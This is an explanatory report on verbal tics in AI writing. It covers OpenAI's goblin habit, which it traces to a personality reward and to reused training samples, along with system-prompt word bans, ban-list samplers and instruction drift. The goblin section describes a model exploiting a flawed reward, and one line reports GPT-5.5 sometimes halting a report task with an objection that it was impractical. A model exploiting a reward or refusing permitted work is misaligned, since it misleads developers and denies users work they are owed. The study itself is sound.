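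The program's precision, the share of its hits that were genuine, was 0.82 on model text and 0.17 on human text. Boggia's totals imply that about 18 of 22 hits were genuine in the model passages and 5 of 29 in the human ones. The program also missed 21 of the 44 genuine corrections. In speech, most of the corrections it missed were marked with Italian equivalents of phrases like "that is" or "let's say".

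So most of what the program counted as human use of the figure may be something else. If the same precision held for the English texts, the human rate in oratory would fall from 14.9 to about 2.5 and the model rate from 33.5 to about 27.5, raising the index from 2.2 to about 11. In informal answers, the index would rise from 0.2 to about 0.8, and most of the apparent underuse would disappear. These numbers are only illustrative, because Boggia did not check the English program separately and the calculation ignores the corrections that the program missed.

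The same problem affects the target in the Italian tests. If a model and a human author both score 12 per 10,000 words, about 10 of the model's hits would be genuine but only about 2 of the author's. A model tuned to the "human rate" would therefore still use the construction about five times as often as people do. If so, Sonnet and Opus at zero were closer to human writing than the adapter setting that matched the human rate almost exactly. But five genuine hits are very weak evidence, and so are the Italian human rates, which come from a few old speeches and one essayist, the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria.

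Zamaraeva and colleagues found a similar difference. Their search for "X, not Y" was correct 38% of the time in papers from 2019 and 94% of the time in papers from 2026. Part of the difference arose because they had to extract the older papers from PDF files, which garbles sentences. Silvennoinen avoided this problem by judging every case by hand, which is slow but gives a much more reliable baseline.

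### Matching people or removing the figure

Boggia argues that models should use the construction as often as human writers do in each genre, and that removing it altogether would damage good writing. Using it to correct a claim can make an argument clearer and more honest, while a "not just X but Y" sentence that suits a keynote speech would be grating in a hospital discharge summary. Cybernetic Forests' *It's Not Just X. It's Y* similarly defends the construction as a useful way to question what readers assume.

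A target rate makes sense only across many texts. At 14 corrections per 10,000 words, a 200-word email would average 0.28. Someone writing one email can only include the sentence or leave it out, and loses little by banning it. A developer who sets the default style for millions of answers can aim for a rate, and has more reason to, because a ban at that scale would also remove corrections that readers need.

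Even if a model matched the rate, it would still matter which corrections it makes. Two researchers on Zamaraeva's team judged 1,000 uses of "rather than" without seeing which papers they came from. One found 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying, and the other found 0% and 8.3% annoying. Both expected the newer uses to annoy them more, and they seldom agreed on which ones did. In the annoying uses, writers tended to praise the chosen alternative and disparage the rejected one, which was often a position no competent researcher would hold. If writers used the phrase as rarely as in 2019 but in the same way as in 2026, about one use in ten would still annoy each of these readers.

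An instruction could tell the model to deny a claim only if the reader is likely to believe it, which describes the purpose of the "not X but Y" sentence instead of its form or frequency. A model that followed this instruction would keep the sentence about the clinic and drop the one about the bakery. Neither Boggia nor Zamaraeva and colleagues tested such an instruction.

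## OpenAI's instruction against mentioning goblins

From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. For example, a model might tell a programmer with a slow website that there was "a little goblin in the cache". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, attributes the habit to a reward used in training. The next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added a ban on goblins to a system prompt.

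### Tracing the word

The investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not say how common the words had been before, so "goblin" may still have been rare. The company did not find the increase especially alarming at the time.

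The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time it was clearly concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its system prompt described a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and enjoy the strangeness of the world. The excerpts OpenAI published mention no creatures. Yet Nerdy produced 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin" in only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

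The word "goblin" had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected its training was a cause, though a request for playful language might by itself produce a few mentions. The company used reinforcement learning to make models better at keeping to a chosen personality. This method makes answers more likely if an automatic scorer rates them highly.

OpenAI compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for answers with either word. If the words had made no difference, those answers would have scored higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI did not report the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores, so it is unclear how strongly the reward favoured the words. Still, OpenAI could track the word during training,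 which Juzek and Ward could not do with the words their raters preferred.

### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as training went on, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. As a made-up example, if "goblin" went from 5 to 10 in every 100 answers with the prompt, it might also have gone from 1 to 2 in every 1,000 answers without it. If the model had learned to use the word only when asked to be nerdy, the rate without the prompt would have stayed at 1 in 1,000.

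Such spread is possible because the same network writes both kinds of answer, and training changes weights that it uses for every input. A change that makes "goblin" more likely after the personality prompt can therefore make it more likely after other prompts. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a learned behaviour stays within the condition that produced it.

The company's reuse of model-written answers could then spread the word further. OpenAI describes a loop that starts when the scorer rewards playful answers, some of which contain "goblin". Training makes such answers more likely, so the word appears more often in the model's next samples. Developers then use some of these samples as example answers for supervised fine-tuning. They may have picked an answer because it explained something well, but the model learns from the whole answer, including the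 word "goblin". When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were justified.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit did not depend entirely on the personality's prompt. OpenAI's explanation of where the habit began is convincing. Its explanation of how the habit spread is less certain, because OpenAI did not report training one model with the reward and another without it, or measure how much the reused answers contributed.

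Other rewards have damaged a model's style too. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with rewards based on grading criteria. The model's score for repeated word sequences rose from 11.51 to 13.58, and strings of meaningless symbols appeared in its stories. Another version of the training, which compared answers in pairs and used a staged curriculum, lowered the repetition score to 7.52, so the harm depended on how the reward was designed.

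### The ban in Codex

OpenAI employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent, immediately noticed that it often mentioned goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them to Codex's system prompt.

The instruction became public because OpenAI publishes the code of Codex's command-line version. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the prompt barred the model from talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The same sentence appeared twice, once after a line about matching the tone to the model's personality and once right after a ban on platitudes of the form "I will do X, not Y", which is similar to the bakery sentence.

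The instruction names the same six creatures that OpenAI had identified as tics. Its exception lets the model judge whether a word serves a purpose, which a simple word filter cannot do. Someone programming a fantasy game, for example, may need a goblin. However, the prompt includes "goblin" in every session, and naming a word might make the model more likely to use it.

OpenAI gave no figure for how well the instruction worked, just as Altman had given none for em dashes. It published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, for anyone who wants to "let the creatures run free". Researchers could measure the instruction's effect by running the same coding tasks with and without those lines and counting the mentions of creatures.

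The other evidence is more about the habit than about whether the instruction worked. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, pointed out that developers usually keep system prompts as short as possible. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, he inferred that the model would mention goblins a lot without the instruction. Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched his chats with agents that ran GPT-5.5 in a separate program, OpenClaw. He found that at least one had used "goblin" several times in a day, apparently to mean something like "thingy". Gizmodo reported that Nick Pash, who works on Codex, told him this was "one of the reasons" for the rule. An instruction in one product's prompt is a limited fix, because other programs, such as OpenClaw, can run the same model with different instructions.

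### The repair in training

For later models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. This kind of repair works in every product that uses the model. But it came too late for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI first had to find the cause, which took months after the first warning. The line in Codex's prompt could take effect as soon as OpenAI added it, even if no one understood the cause. As with any prompt, though, deleting the line would bring the habit back.

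A filter can also remove useful examples along with the tics. OpenAI did not explain how it treated fairy tales or legitimate mentions of frogs, and it gave no measurements from a model trained after the repair.

The repair removed one faulty reward, but a reward for writing like a human could go wrong in the same way. OpenAI had built the faulty reward to make models follow a style instruction. The scorer measured playfulness imperfectly and gave extra credit for mentioning creatures. If a scorer for human-like writing slightly preferred answers that opened with a short personal anecdote, the trained model might open far too many answers that way, and readers would soon recognise the anecdotes as a sign of machine writing.

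### Anthropic's rules on wording and lists

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude chat apps, so readers can track a style rule from one model to the next. In the February 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic instructed the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". It removed the rule in the April prompt for Opus 4.7. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, presumed that the new model no longer had the habit of using these words.

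The rule was back by September. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the same three words and adds the reason that Claude is honest by default and such words "come off as disingenuous". The programmer Drew Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls the rule a "hot fix", a quick patch for a finished product. He suspects that the overuse of "honestly" was hard to remove in training or was reported too late. A late report would closely resemble the goblin case, but Anthropic has not confirmed either explanation.

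The patch for Opus 5 is longer. The 9 November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) keeps the ban on the three words and tells Claude to write the way a knowledgeable person would talk. It also rules out asides between em dashes, "not X, but Y" framing, sentences that use a colon to set up a reveal, and stock phrases such as "worth noting" and "honest caveat". A ban on "honestly" would not have caught "honest caveat". *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) points out that a ban list can change a model's wording without changing the judgments behind it. For example, a model can keep vouching for its own sincerity without using any of the banned words.

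The Opus 5 prompt breaks some of its own rules by putting asides between em dashes and referring to what is "genuinely contested". Anthropic published the prompt without compliance figures, so it is unclear whether this weakens the instructions. Wu and colleagues, who searched for evidence up to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of style for the newest models of eight developers. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Claude receives further instructions that Anthropic leaves out of the published prompts, so a rule missing from them may still exist elsewhere.

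One of Anthropic's formatting rules may have created a new sign of machine writing. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to write reports and explanations in prose without bullet points, unless the user asked for a list, and to put any lists into sentences. Breunig thinks Fable 5 and Opus 5 ended up writing bulleted lists with the bullets removed, "Short, curt points compressed into dense paragraphs". Anthropic relaxed the rule in the Fable 5.1 prompt. Claude may now use lists wherever they make the text clearer, but it leaves out formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, where formatting could seem too formal.

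Breunig's diagnosis is plausible, especially since a markdown ban also changed how often some models used em dashes. But he didn't count anything, and he blames the prompt only in part. Developers can use the same models through the API without the chat app's prompt. If the dense paragraphs are just as common there, something other than the prompt must be causing them, probably training.

Examples in a prompt can shape the output more directly. In one from the Fable 5.1 prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude declines to draw Sonic, a protected character, and offers a "grinning comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl" instead. When Willison sent Claude that exact request, it unsurprisingly offered the same axolotl in almost the same words. He wonders whether the example also makes the model slightly more likely to mention axolotls in other conversations, but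 he did not test this.

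## Long lists of banned phrases, and why they go out of date

Anthropic has a rule against three words, "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". A systematic comparison of a model's writing with human writing turns up thousands more, and a user could ban them all. But a model probably can't follow a list that long, and the next model will have different habits.

### Counting what a model overuses

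Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, build ban lists automatically. For each word or phrase *p*, they calculate a frequency ratio:

ρ(*p*) = frequency of *p* in the model's text ÷ frequency of *p* in human text

A ratio of 50 means the model uses the phrase fifty times as often as people do. The researchers had models write 2,000 stories each from creative-writing prompts posted on Reddit. In the stories by Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, "shimmered" had a ratio of 2,882 and the name "Elara" a ratio of 85,513. The researchers removed common words such as "against" and "her" before counting phrases, so "heart hammered ribs", which had a ratio of 1,192, covers "her heart hammered against her ribs" and its variants.

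A huge ratio doesn't always mean readers will notice the word. If people write "Elara" once in 100 million words, a ratio of 85,513 means it appears in the model's stories about once every 1,200 words, which is hard to miss. If people write another word once in 10 billion words, the same ratio means it appears about once every 117,000 words, and few readers will see it twice.

Paech and colleagues used Reddit stories and old books from Project Gutenberg as the human baseline for phrases, which suits fiction, but for single words they used wordfreq, a general list of word frequencies. Of 67 models, 82% had "muttered" among their 120 most overused words, and 73% had "nodded". Characters in human novels often mutter and nod as well, so these ratios partly measure the difference between fiction and everyday text. Paech and colleagues also warn that a list drawn from stories will not fit professional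 writing.

### Does naming a word make it likelier?

A common objection to ban lists is that telling a model to avoid a word makes the word more likely, much as a person told not to think of a pink elephant thinks of one. Paech and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust instructions. They cite *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), which reports tests of chatbots with a forbidden topic, such as an adviser on British universities that must not bring up American ones. The researchers wrote conversations that led towards the forbidden topic, and GPT-4 judged whether the model's last reply mentioned it.

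| Model | Mentions without the ban | Mentions with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The paper's table shows that forbidding a topic backfired in one small model, where mentions rose by 3 percentage points with a stated uncertainty of 1.3. GPT-4 mentioned the topic less than half as often once the prompt forbade it. The paper's introduction still presents the backfire as a general fact.

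Later experiments found more of an effect, under rather special conditions. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that Boggia adapted, 2,500 prompts that each called for a one-word answer, and then banned that answer. For instance, the model had to complete "The capital of France is" without using "Paris". Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the word if nothing forbade it. The chance of a violation under the ban followed this curve:

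p(violation) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

At P₀ = 0.5 the exponent is 1.57, which gives a violation rate of about 17%. For words that the model would have used at least 80% of the time without the ban, the measured rate was 44%. That is a poor result for such a simple rule, although the ban did reduce how often the model used those words.

The backfire appeared among words with a P₀ below 0.2. In 62 of these 1,004 prompts, the forbidden word was the model's most likely answer under the ban, and the ban had raised its probability by 41 percentage points on average. In the other 942, the ban had lowered the word's probability by 2 points on average, so the two effects roughly cancel across all 1,004. A simple explanation for the 62 failures is that Rana had chosen every banned word because it was the best answer to its question, so the ban revealed the answer when the model didn't know it.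 A ban on "tapestry" in a request for a travel article gives no such hint.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) banned a word, added other text, and then measured the word's probability. The probability rebounded, more strongly after longer passages and after passages with related meaning. Repetition helped keep it down. A later version of the paper covers nine models. A rise in probability can matter in a long text, but it may only be from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, which no reader would notice.

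In tests on ordinary writing, models usually obey a ban on a single word. GPT-4o did so 95% of the time in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025). *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models and found that a forbidden word stayed out of 98% of answers when it was the only rule. A ban on a single letter succeeded in only 47%. Both rules are prohibitions, so negative wording can't explain the difference. A model writing normally will use the letter in almost every sentence, but it might not have used the word even without the ban. The success rate would therefore be lower than 98% for words that the model uses often.

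Some evidence suggests that positive wording works better, but not consistently. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested the wording of rules in the standing instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. In one experiment, prohibitions did significantly worse than direct instructions in two of four combinations of agent and model. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared six ways of phrasing an instruction about an exact count. One version with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with the positive version, but another version with "avoid" did about as well as the positive one. Moving the target later in the positive version lowered compliance by 18.2 points, so word order could account for most of the 20.5-point drop.

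The claim that banning a word makes it more likely to appear is therefore weak as a general rule. Freeburg's explicit ban on em dashes also reduced the number of em dashes in every model that still used them. Users have little reason to worry that naming a phrase will make it more common, though it is still worth giving a replacement when they know one.

### How many rules at once?

A list of 200 banned phrases gives a model 200 rules to follow. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on writing a business report under 10 to 500 rules, each requiring the report to include a certain word. At 500 rules, the best model included 68% of the words. Models also tended to follow earlier rules more reliably.

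These limits have since risen considerably. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test on newer models. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, the newer models included all 500 words, so the company lengthened the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words when the list reached about 750. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them at 5,000, although its responses sometimes stopped with an objection that the report was impractical.

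To include "logistics", a model needs only one suitable sentence anywhere in the report, but a ban on a word applies to every sentence. Results look much worse when rules of both kinds are mixed. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) asked five models for a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same, including a word-count range, a fixed closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. The table shows the share of essays that broke no rules.

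| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Even a score of zero can result from small chances of failure, because they add up across many rules, as they do across the em dashes in an essay. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each of the 40 rules independently with a probability of 96.5%, about 24% of its essays would have been perfect, which is what Eliav found. Such failures are tolerable for style, since a reader won't mind one "vibrant" in an essay from which the list has removed thirty other clichés, but a company that needs certain words never to appear cannot rely on the prompt.

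Eliav also found that headings and bullet points gave no reliable advantage over plain text. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth, so the results don't support general advice on where to put them.

Vasileva's rules were harder, and included exact sentence counts and sentences in order of length. With *k* rules at once, the average chance that a model followed any given one was about 72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1), or 41% at eight rules. Models followed all eight in 5.7% of cases. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, followed every rule less than half the time when given seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Asking a model to plan first did not help. Having the model check and revise its answer raised the rate of complete success by 0 to 11.5 percentage points in three models.

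When rules were combined, compliance fell most for those that need tracking throughout a text, such as a word count. A ban on a word was among the rules models followed most reliably. Vasileva found that they obeyed it 90% of the time on average over lists of 1 to 12 rules. Kutomanov's (2026) survey of this research, in *Instruction Capacity*, describes a similar result by Mittal, who gave models a difficult task alongside rules about form. Compliance with prohibitions hardly dropped, while compliance with rules about the end of the answer dropped most.

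Kutomanov's own experiment is closer to a long ban list with substitutes. GPT-4o mini had to replace certain words with others throughout a meaningless text, and followed about 37 or 38 such rules at 95% accuracy. When every word in the text needed replacing, it managed only 18 or 19. GPT-4o mini is old and small, so current models can probably handle more, but the drop suggests that the difficulty depends on how often the rules apply as well as how many there are. A ban on 200 phrases that the model rarely uses may therefore be easier to follow than a ban on 20 that it would otherwise use in every paragraph.

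### Removing phrases as the model writes

Paech and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the list of banned phrases, such as "voice barely above a whisper", out of the prompt. Their Antislop sampler is a program that runs alongside the model and intervenes as it chooses *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

1. After each new token, the program searches the text so far for banned phrases. It does nothing at "voice", because most sentences with that word are harmless.
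2. When "whisper" completes the phrase, the program goes back to the place where "voice" began and discards everything from there on.
3. It lowers the probability of "voice" at that place.
4. The model chooses again from the likely candidates and continues from the new word.

Going back to the start of the phrase matters because there are many alternatives before "voice". After "her voice barely above a", the most likely next word for almost any model is "whisper", and there is no good alternative.

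The formula for the third step is p_new = p_old × 10^(−10*s*), where *s* is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. A stronger ban removes more clichés, but also more words that the text needs. Paech and colleagues work through an example in which a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the list. The model has written "The art of" and gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99. The next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. At a strength of 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.99 × 10^(−2) = 0.0099. "Mural" now has about 5% of that probability, and the sampler excludes any candidate with less than 10% of the probability of the most likely one, so "Tapestry" remains the only choice. At a strength of 0.4, the probability of "Tapestry" would fall to 0.000099, and "Mural" would overtake it.

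An older method, token banning, blocks the first token of a forbidden word everywhere. If a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" and "atonic", a ban on "catatonic" also blocks "cat" and every other word that begins with that token. A list of thousands of entries leaves little ordinary English available. In tests on Gemma 3 12B with 8,000 banned patterns, token banning lowered the stories' quality score from GPT-5 from 67.8 to 28 out of 100. The Antislop sampler removed every banned pattern, as expected, because it rejects the same patterns that the researchers count. Its stories also scored slightly higher than the originals. That result is more informative, but the scores come from a model, and the researchers call for human raters to repeat the evaluation.

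The sampler is slow because it keeps discarding text. It produced 69% fewer words per second with 1,000 patterns and 96% fewer with 8,000. A passage that normally takes ten seconds would take about 32 seconds with the shorter list and over four minutes with the longer one. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures and consider lists of that size excessive for most purposes. The sampler also needs the probabilities of the candidate tokens, which an ordinary chat window does not provide.

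To avoid the loss of speed, they train the model on the sampler's corrections. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the rejected token and several plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The training method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), makes the alternatives more likely than the rejected token at that one position. It stops once they lead by a set margin, and it penalises changes to all other tokens. The researchers compared it with DPO, the method behind Boggia's unsuccessful first adapter, using the same training pairs. Quality is again out of 100, and the untrained model scores 67.8. Variety measures the range of vocabulary, with the untrained model at 100.

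| Patterns on the list | Method | Patterns removed | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | FTPO | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| 2,000 | DPO | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| 4,000 | FTPO | 90% | 67.3 | 98 |
| 4,000 | DPO | 81% | 58.2 | 82 |
| 8,000 | FTPO | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| 8,000 | DPO | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

DPO removed most of the patterns too, but it damaged the rest of the writing, and the damage grew as the list got longer. FTPO hardly changed the quality of the writing. It removed only 66% of the patterns on Llama 3.3 70B, where the researchers had to restrict the training to keep the model from repeating itself.

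Paech and colleagues write that instructing a model to avoid listed phrases has "limited efficacy", but neither their main experiments nor their appendices include a model with the list in its prompt. That condition would be the most useful one for anyone deciding whether to write a ban list into a prompt. The sampler may well beat an instruction by a wide margin, particularly with 8,000 patterns, but the paper doesn't show how wide the margin is with 50.

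Banning a phrase also doesn't control what the model writes in its place. A model that can't write "voice barely above a whisper" will use the next most likely phrase, and across thousands of stories that phrase may also become a sign of machine writing. The settings file for the Antislop pipeline allows extra rounds of counting to catch overused phrases that appear only after the first set is removed.

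### Thirteen thousand tells

A list goes out of date even faster when the model changes. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 articles on the same topics by nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Druck works for Graphite, a digital marketing agency, which has a commercial interest in how web articles read but has published its data. Every model received the same prompt, which did not ask it to sound human or to avoid known tells. The results therefore describe the models' default style and don't test any style instruction.

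Graphite found nearly 13,000 tells, which it defined as words, short phrases or patterns with a gap in them that a model used at least twice as often as the human writers did, and often enough overall. One of the more extreme was "less like a ... and more like", which Claude Opus 5 used about 105 times as often as people did. The total overstates the number of separate habits, because a phrase and a longer phrase containing it can both count.

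Sixty-five percent of these tells occurred in only one company's models. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time of the study, tended to use corrections such as "rather than" and "not simply". Claude Opus 5 tended to use superlatives such as "single most", and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to use formal links such as "furthermore". Paech and colleagues likewise found that models from the same family overuse similar phrases, although some habits in fiction are nearly universal. For example, "flickered" was on the lists of 98.5% of their 67 models.

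Successive models from one company also have different tells. Graphite found about 3,700 tells in GPT-6 Astra, slightly more than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Of all the tells found in either model, only 45% appeared in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

If the two models had equally many tells, the 45% of the combined list that they share would be about 62% of each model's own list. Someone who had banned all of Sol's tells would have missed about 1,400 of Astra's and kept about as many rules against phrases that Astra doesn't overuse. The real turnover is probably somewhat smaller, because a phrase that one model uses 2.1 times as often as people do and the next model uses 1.9 times as often counts as a tell that disappeared, even though no reader could notice the change.

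### The famous tells go first

The best-known signs of machine writing have declined the most. Astra used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, and a group of well-known words, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often. But it used phrases that correct or deny something, such as "rather than" and "not just", 12 times as often as the human writers. A ban list from 2024, with "delve" and the em dash at the top, would miss these phrases, which are now Astra's most conspicuous habit.

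Anthropic's models changed just as abruptly. Graphite added Claude Opus 5.5 to the study soon after its release in September 2026. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Opus 5 had used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words, similar to the human rate, while Opus 5.5 used 0.015. An instruction against em dashes would therefore remove almost nothing. The same is true of a ban on "genuinely", which Anthropic had used in its own chat apps, since Opus 5 wrote "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5.

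Other phrases became more common. Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5, and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often. Opus 5.5 produced 2,548 tells in total, compared with 2,666 for Opus 5 and 3,746 for Opus 4.

Models differ in whether they are becoming more human overall. Graphite measured how much each model's word use differed from that of the human writers, with 0 meaning no difference. The difference fell from 0.064 in Opus 5 to 0.052 in Opus 5.5, but rose from 0.101 in GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 in GPT-6 Astra, even though the best-known tells declined. Druck suspects that developers test for the habits people complain about and train them away. That would explain why the best-known tells go first, and it would mean that publishing a list of tells helps make the list obsolete. The study can't confirm this because it covered only finished models.

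A developer can keep a list current by repeating the count for each new model, as the Antislop pipeline does automatically. Someone with only a chat window can replace the list with a description of the fault. Graphite also had Claude Opus 5 score 1,000 articles from each source for "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. Human articles scored 6.65, articles by Opus 5 scored 16.75 and those by Opus 5.5 scored 10.57. Opus 5.5 was still well above the human level, so an instruction against mannered prose would still apply after the individual phrases had changed. Druck told Franzen that he often gives models this instruction and finds it "a pretty good one", though Graphite has not measured its effect.

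## Whether instructions hold over long texts and conversations

Users usually give a style instruction once, at the start. The model may then write a text of many pages, or exchange dozens of messages with someone who never mentions style again. In a long text, everything after the instruction is the model's own writing, but a conversation also includes the user's messages, some of which may change the model's style.

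### Constant and rising rates

Violations can become more noticeable in a long text even if the model follows the instruction equally well throughout. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of paragraphs, independently. The chance of at least one violation in *n* paragraphs is 1 − 0.98^*n*, which is about 10% for 5 paragraphs and 64% for 50. A user who gets a clean email and then finds a banned phrase on page nine of a report may think the model forgot the rule, although its violation rate per paragraph was the same in both.

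*Instruction drift* is a rise in the violation rate itself. If the rate climbed steadily from 2% in the first paragraph to 10% in the fiftieth, the report would contain three violations on average, compared with one at a constant 2%, and about two of the three would be in the second half. Telling drift from a constant rate requires recording where the violations occur. Comparing the report with text written without the instruction also helps, because closing sections may contain more clichés than middle ones even without drift.

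### An early experiment

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French" or an order to respond with lots of joy. The 100 prompts also covered answer formats, characters to play and facts to remember. To test a copy at a given round, the researchers replaced its partner's message with a test question. A short program, such as a language detector for the French rule, then scored the answer from 0 to 1.

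In a study of 200 conversations, Meta's Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its system prompt. It also began to follow its conversation partner's prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions better, but its score still dropped by 10%. Both models are obsolete, and speaking French is a much cruder requirement than writing plain prose. The study remains useful mainly for its attempt to explain the drift.

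### Why an instruction might weaken

One proposed cause is *attention*, the mechanism by which a model weighs all the earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights that add up to 1, so text written after the instruction can take weight away from it. If a head weighted every token equally, a 100-token instruction would get 10% of the weight in a 1,000-token conversation and 1% in a 10,000-token one.

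Li and colleagues tracked this share in one head of a smaller Llama 2 model and found a different pattern. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote an answer, then dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If that holds generally, a long conversation should weaken an instruction more than a long answer does. But the measurement covers only 12 conversations with a model that could process at most 4,096 tokens at a time, so we can't infer from it what happens in a 5,000-word essay.

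The researchers then raised the instruction's share of attention with a method called split-softmax, which replaces the share π with π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention to everything else. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model followed its system prompt more reliably but was somewhat less accurate on a general-knowledge test. So extra attention strengthens an instruction, but this doesn't prove that lost attention caused the drift, because the boost might also make up for a decline with some other cause.

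Another possible cause is that models imitate the text in front of them, including their own. Earlier answers in a conversation act as examples for the next one. This should help at first, since ten answers without a dash make an eleventh without a dash more likely. But once the model uses a dash, that becomes an example too, and more dashes may follow. Llama 2 seems to adopt its partner's instruction through the same process, by imitating the partner's text.

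OpenAI says in its developer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, that during longer tasks the model can carry shorthand from its own reasoning, or from other agents, into the final answer. OpenAI suggests prompting the model to write the answer anew for its reader and not to adopt the style of the reasoning. It gives no figures for how often the shorthand carries over or how well the prompt works.

*DIAL* (2026) provides some evidence that attention is not the whole explanation. It tested a method that alters a model's internal activations at every token, which should depend much less on attention to a distant instruction. In ten-turn conversations where the model had to keep bringing a given concept into its answers, this method scored 0.75 at turn ten, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary prompt. But over turns two to ten, the altered model still scored 0.65 lower than when it received the same requests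 separately. This suggests that the accumulated conversation weakened the concept's influence even though the method was applied at every token. The decline may be partly because the method was trained only on single answers, since training on long contexts reduced it.

### Fifty turns with the same rule

The longest recent test, *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, in which an invented person asks an assistant about daily activities. The assistant's rules came from real users' requests and included "Don't use any pronouns" and "All responses must be snarky". The researchers dropped any rule that models tended to follow without being told, which makes the test relevant to style instructions, since these also have to work against a model's defaults. They also dropped rules that could only be judged by taste, such as "Write a creative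 response", so the results provide little evidence about requests to sound natural.

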